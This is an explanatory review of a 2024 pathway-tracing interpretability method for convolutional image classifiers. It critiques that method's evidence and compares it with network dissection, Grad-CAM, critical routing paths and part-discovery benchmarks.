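One of the paper's main findings is that a pixel's largest pathways tend to lead to units that are important for classification. Lyu and colleagues call these "concept units", whether or not they match a concept that people can name. They tested the finding without the optional step 5, because removing all other units in that step would have made it true by construction. In six CIFAR photographs and eight MNIST digits, the ten units with the largest pathways in each layer were almost the same as the ten important ones.

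However, the important units in this comparison are those with the largest activation maps. Bau and colleagues removed the units for ski resorts to see whether the classifier got worse, but Lyu and colleagues did not test their important units this way.

Some agreement between large maps and large pathways is also automatic. A unit whose map is zero everywhere has no open routes, so it ranks last on both measures. A unit that is active at many positions has many open routes and often a large total activation. Jung and colleagues found a similar effect in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where the rank correlation between route counts and values rose from −0.06 before the ReLU to 0.92 after it. They attribute such high correlations to the many entries that are zero.

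### Differences between categories

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the code of part areas differs between classes by running an analysis of variance on 60 CIFAR photographs, six from each class. The ratio of variation between classes to variation within them, F, was 2.98, above the threshold of 2.08 for significance at the 5 percent level.

With ten classes and 60 photographs, an F of 2.98 means differences between classes account for about 35 percent of the variation. Even if class made no difference, it would account for about 15 percent on average by chance. The result is good evidence that the classes differ, but not that they are "clearly distinguishable", as the paper says. Predicting the class of new photographs from their codes would test this more directly.

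Some difference is also expected because the network classified these photographs correctly, which requires its later layers to differ between classes in some way. If Jung and colleagues' result for a small CIFAR network holds for VGG-16, the pattern of active and inactive entries would be enough to produce these differences. The test can't show whether tracing routes from individual pixels adds anything.

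### Altered images

Lyu and colleagues used the same code to study adversarial images, which they made with the fast gradient sign method. This method changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error. After this change, for example, the network classified a photograph of a deer as an airplane. They compared 400 groups of three images: the original photograph, the altered one and a real photograph from the class that the network now chose.

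The altered photograph's code was farther from the real airplane's than the original deer's code was, even though the network gave the altered photograph and the airplane the same label. The differences between the three sets of distances were highly significant (F = 98.7 against a critical value of 3.0). The test treats the 1,200 distances as independent, but the three distances in each group share images, so this F is not fully reliable. The greater distance is also hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that the altered image's pathways gradually move towards those of the target class.

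Each group of rotated or cropped images contained an original, an altered version that kept its label, an altered version that the network labelled differently, and a photograph from the new class. In 297 groups with rotated images, the original and its two altered versions were closer to each other than any of them was to the photograph. The 189 groups with cropped images gave similar results.

In these experiments, the code follows the content of the picture more closely than it follows the network's answer. This may be because the code has a number for every unit in all 18 layers, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. Lyu and colleagues conjecture that matching pathways could help explain how brains recognise moving or partly hidden objects, but their experiments involve only artificial networks.

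### The comparison with Grad-CAM

Lyu and colleagues compared only their saliency maps with those of another method. They applied Grad-CAM to 12 CIFAR photographs of horses and cats, using a layer with 8 by 8 maps. Grad-CAM produced the same map for all 12, which they call "obviously wrong", while they describe the regions marked by the pathway maps as accurate.

Identical maps suggest that the baseline was not working, because Grad-CAM computes each map from the photograph's activations, which should differ between photographs. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the pathway maps are better than Grad-CAM's.

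The pathway maps may also look accurate only because they resemble the photograph. If the filter terms are small, each pixel's largest strength is roughly its brightness multiplied by a route count that changes slowly across the image. The map would then trace the outline of a bright object on a dark background even if the classifier ignored the object. This could also explain why an image's strongest pathways show similar shapes in all 18 layers, a similarity that Lyu and colleagues attribute to every pixel spreading through the same filters.

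The preprint by Lyu and colleagues has had only one version, from February 2024, and Elsevier published the paper later that year. There is no known public code or independent replication. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to choose details that the equations don't specify, such as how to scale the pixel values and how many units to treat as important.

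## How do pathway parts compare with the regions found by network dissection?

Network dissection starts from a unit and finds the pixels that activate it, while the pathway method starts from a pixel and finds the units it reaches most strongly. Both methods pair a unit with a region of the photograph, but the regions can differ even for the same unit and photograph.

### The objection to matching units with concepts

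Lyu and colleagues cite the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues for its method of finding the regions that activate concept units. They object that the overlap between a unit's activation region and an outlined object is only a statistical result and doesn't explain how the network comes to respond to the object's shape. They also object to methods that depend on an outside model or data set for their concepts. Lyu and colleagues argue that pathways explain the network's internal process because they follow its own filters.

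Lyu and colleagues are right about the labels. An IoU of 9 percent with "airplane" summarises where a unit was active across many photographs, and any other mechanism that produced the same activation maps would get the same score. But they leave out the removal experiments in the 2020 study, which directly test what the network depends on. Their own main results are also correlations between rankings and differences between averages.

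Pathways add detail that an activation region lacks. For a pixel on a car's wheel, the method gives 5,696 strengths, one for each map in 18 layers. These numbers measure how strongly the pixel reaches each unit, but they don't show what pattern the unit responds to or why that pattern helps to identify a car.

### One photograph of a car

Imagine a photograph of a car and a layer with three units. Network dissection has already set a threshold for each unit from a large collection of photographs. These are invented activation values at four pixels:

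| Pixel on the | Unit 1 (threshold 8) | Unit 2 (threshold 30) | Unit 3 (threshold 5) | In the activation region of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 12 | 20 | 1 | Unit 1 |
| Door | 3 | 25 | 2 | None |
| Window | 2 | 22 | 9 | Unit 3 |
| Road | 1 | 18 | 1 | None |

The pathway method uses no thresholds. It compares the strengths with which each pixel reaches the three units:

| Pixel on the | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | In the part for |
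|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 40 | 55 | 20 | Unit 2 |
| Door | 30 | 60 | 25 | Unit 2 |
| Window | 25 | 35 | 45 | Unit 3 |
| Road | 20 | 50 | 15 | Unit 2 |

Both methods pair the window with unit 3. They differ on the wheel because unit 2 has high values everywhere. Network dissection corrects for this with a threshold of 30 for unit 2, whereas the pathway method compares the units' strengths directly. Keeping two pathways per pixel would add the wheel to unit 1's part, but it would also add the door and the road.

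A unit's part also depends on which other units it is compared with, whereas its activation region does not. If we left unit 2 out of the comparison, the wheel, door and road would all move to unit 1, although nothing about unit 1 had changed. With three pathways per pixel, every pixel belongs to exactly three parts in each layer. In a layer of 512 units, the 1 percent threshold used in 2020 puts the average pixel in about five activation regions, but a patch of plain road may be in none.

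Ranking pathway strengths within one photograph can also be an advantage. If the photograph were so dark that every number in both tables halved, no activation value would exceed its threshold, and network dissection would find no regions. The pathway strengths would stay in the same order, so the pathway method would find the same parts. It also needs only this one photograph, while network dissection needs thousands to set its thresholds.

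Network dissection then checks its regions against the outlines in its image collection. If the collection includes outlines of wheels, a unit that activates on doors will get a low IoU with "wheel". Lyu and colleagues instead identify the parts of their car photograph, such as the car's body and the background, by looking at them. They also found that allowing only one pathway per pixel produced fewer parts with less complete shapes, and concluded that a part's shape is not unique. Activation regions also change with the threshold, but researchers can compare thresholds using the outlines.

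### When a map has only one entry

The pathway method's advantage is clearest in the deepest layers of a network that takes small images. For a 32 by 32 pixel photograph, the five groups of layers in VGG-16 have maps of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 entries per side. After the last pooling step, each map has a single entry.

Enlarging that entry gives all 1,024 pixels the same value, so a unit's activation region is either the whole photograph or nothing. If a wheel covers 50 pixels, every unit that exceeds its threshold has an IoU of 50 / 1,024, or 4.9 percent, with "wheel" in this photograph, whether the unit is responding to the wheel, the sky or the whole car.

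Tracing can still separate the pixels because it keeps a total for each one from the first layer onwards. This is how Lyu and colleagues get about three parts for their car even at the last pooling layer.

This is an advantage over enlarging a map, but not over every other method, because a gradient or relevance map that starts from the single entry also gives each pixel its own value. The problem is also much smaller for the 224 by 224 pixel photographs common in network dissection, because the last convolutional maps of VGG-16 then have 14 by 14 entries.

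It is also unclear whether the parts in these deep layers correspond to anything. The best available check uses images with up to three separate digits, because anyone can see how to divide them. Lyu and colleagues report that the network treats such an image as a whole instead of dividing it by digit. That may be true, but the method's arithmetic also tends to merge parts in deeper layers, whatever the network has learned, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

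### Why large pathways lead to active units

Much of the agreement between the largest pathways and the largest activation maps is built into the method. Here are two pixels and two units, without the 1 that the method adds to each weight:

```
                       unit A            unit B

pixel 1 (value 2)      2 × 0.5 = 1.0     2 × 0.1 = 0.2
pixel 2 (value 3)      3 × 0.4 = 1.2     3 × 0.3 = 0.9

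total                  2.2               1.1
```

The network adds up the products in each column to get a unit's activation, while the tracing follows each row to find how strongly a pixel reaches each unit. Because both use the same products, the unit with the larger activation also has the larger total pathway strength. This also holds in deeper layers if the ReLU and pooling masks are held fixed, apart from the effect of the biases.

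Adding 1 to the weights breaks the exact equality. The totals become 7.2 and 6.1, so their order stays the same in this example, but it could change in others. The masks still make agreement more likely, because an inactive unit has no open routes.

Lyu and colleagues give nearly the same explanation, attributing the agreement to the tracing's use of the trained filters, only rotated. But they also present the agreement as a finding about the network, and they say that a similar match in an adversarial image "once again proves" it. They report that the smallest pathways also match the least active units. These matches are a useful check that the tracing follows the right network, but weak evidence that the traced units matter for the classification.

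### Two meanings of "concept unit"

For Bau and colleagues, a concept unit matches something people can name. For Lyu and colleagues, it is important for classification, judged by the size of its activation map. That leaves three different properties:

| Property of the unit | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| It matches a nameable concept | Compare its activation regions with outlined examples |
| The classifier depends on it | Remove it and measure the loss of accuracy |
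| It is strongly active in this photograph | Add up its activation map |

A unit can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a snow unit may be highly active in a photograph of a polar bear without helping to identify the bear.

The statement that large pathways lead to concept units therefore means only that they lead to highly active units. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether those units match a nameable concept, such as a wheel or window.

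### What other pathway methods test

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023) write in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways* that there are no correct answers to check a pathway explanation against. Researchers have to use indirect tests, and work on other pathway methods has taken these tests further than the 2024 paper did.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the units that a network needs in order to keep its answer for one photograph. They multiplied each unit's output by an adjustable number called a gate, which can't be negative. All the gates start at 1, and 30 steps of training on that photograph reduce this quantity:

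```
difference from the original prediction  +  0.05 × (sum of the gates)
```

The second term pushes gates towards zero, and the units whose gates stay open form the path. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the average path contained 13.5 percent of the units. To test the paths, Wang and colleagues silenced the 1 percent of units in each path that had the largest gates, about six units per photograph. The share of photographs with the correct top answer fell by 34 percentage points.

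They also tried removing the least active units, 2 percent at a time, until the network's prediction changed. On average, it changed with 89 percent of the units still in place. Small activations can therefore matter, so there is reason to doubt that the size of a unit's activation map measures its importance. The comparison with the gates is uneven, though, because this procedure can only remove units, while a gate can also amplify a unit up to tenfold.

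Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* how a pruned network can give the same answer as the full network but reach it in a different way. Suppose that when the full network processes a photograph, unit C receives 4 from unit A and −6 from unit B. The sum is −2, so the ReLU outputs zero and C plays no part in the answer. If pruning removes B, C's value rises to 4, and the pruned network may then depend on it.

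To show how much pruned paths can differ from the original computation, Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning procedure to find irrelevant paths. About 69 percent of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the original network. With the gates of Wang and colleagues, about 8 percent had been inactive, so most of those paths did reflect the original computation. The inactive share was higher when the gates started from random values instead of 1.

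The 2024 method avoids this error because its masks block every route through an inactive unit. But blocking those routes doesn't ensure that the remaining ones matter. Khakzar and colleagues select neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, which is zero for any inactive neuron. They then hold the other neurons constant and compute a gradient through the selected ones to map the important pixels.

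They tested these maps in two ways that Lyu and colleagues did not. They replaced a ResNet-50's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and confirmed that the maps changed. They also erased the pixels that the maps ranked as most important from photographs and trained new networks on the edited photographs. Accuracy fell about as much as when they chose the pixels with Grad-CAM, and it fell less when they chose them with plain gradients.

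In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group similar activations in each of several layers and define an image's path as the sequence of groups it falls into, so a path need not involve routes between units. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most cats and a blue patch to most dogs. One path contained 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch. When they randomised the patch colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 percent, which confirmed that it relied on patch colour, as the paths had indicated.

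In another test, a simple model given only an image's path predicted a hair-colour classifier's output about 90 percent of the time. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as statistical correlations, not causes, so a path does not explain how the network works. Lyu and colleagues find the same limitation in network dissection.

### Scoring parts against labels

Researchers in the neighbouring field of part discovery also divide objects into parts without part labels, but they then compare the results with parts that people have marked. Guo, Bai and colleagues (2020) did this with cars and a VGG-16 in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Feature Alignment*, so their work shows how the imagined car photograph could be tested. They grouped the network's activations into 512 candidate parts, then refined these by aligning the maps of similar photographs so that each candidate responded at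 the same place on each car.

Guo and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a marked part. Refining the groups raised the mean average precision from 32.2 to 35.5 percent for cars, and from 29.7 to 37.8 percent across six kinds of vehicle. The method was often wrong even though it was designed to find parts, and they could measure how often only because they had labels.

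Newer methods mostly use vision transformers and are scored on how they divide the whole object into parts. A common score is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the discovered parts and the marked parts agree on whether two pixels belong together. A random division scores about zero, as does one that puts the whole object in one part.

Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, compare several methods on photographs of birds, each divided into 16 parts. One comes from *PDiscoFormer* (2024), which trains a network with only the names of the bird species. Another comes from *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025), which trains a network to fill in hidden patches:

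| Method | Training on the birds | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of DINO patches | None | 35.1% |
| Rawlekar and colleagues | None | 46.0% |
| *PDiscoFormer* | Species names | 50.0% |
| Filling in hidden patches | No labels | 66.6% |

A high score means that the parts resemble the ones people marked, not necessarily the network's own divisions. Rawlekar and colleagues scored 39.0 percent when they took the edges of parts from the network's own values, and higher when they took them from contrast in the photograph. Pathway parts could therefore score poorly and still describe the network correctly, though a poor score would be evidence against calling them wheels or windows.

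A good score may also not show where a part's evidence comes from. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested transformer classifiers that explain their answers by the parts of an object. When they replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, existing models still credited the part with 75 to 95 percent of its original evidence. When they made the models process each part alone, PDiscoFormer's accuracy on birds fell by 33 percentage points. Retraining the last layers under this restriction recovered only some of the loss, so unfamiliar input does not fully explain the drop.

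Tomczyk and colleagues trace the problem in transformers to attention. Convolutional networks don't have attention, but small photographs create a similar risk. By the end of the fourth group in VGG-16, the theoretical receptive field is 92 pixels wide, so each entry can depend on all of a 32-pixel photograph. Even if a region exactly covered the car's wheel, the door could have contributed to its activation.
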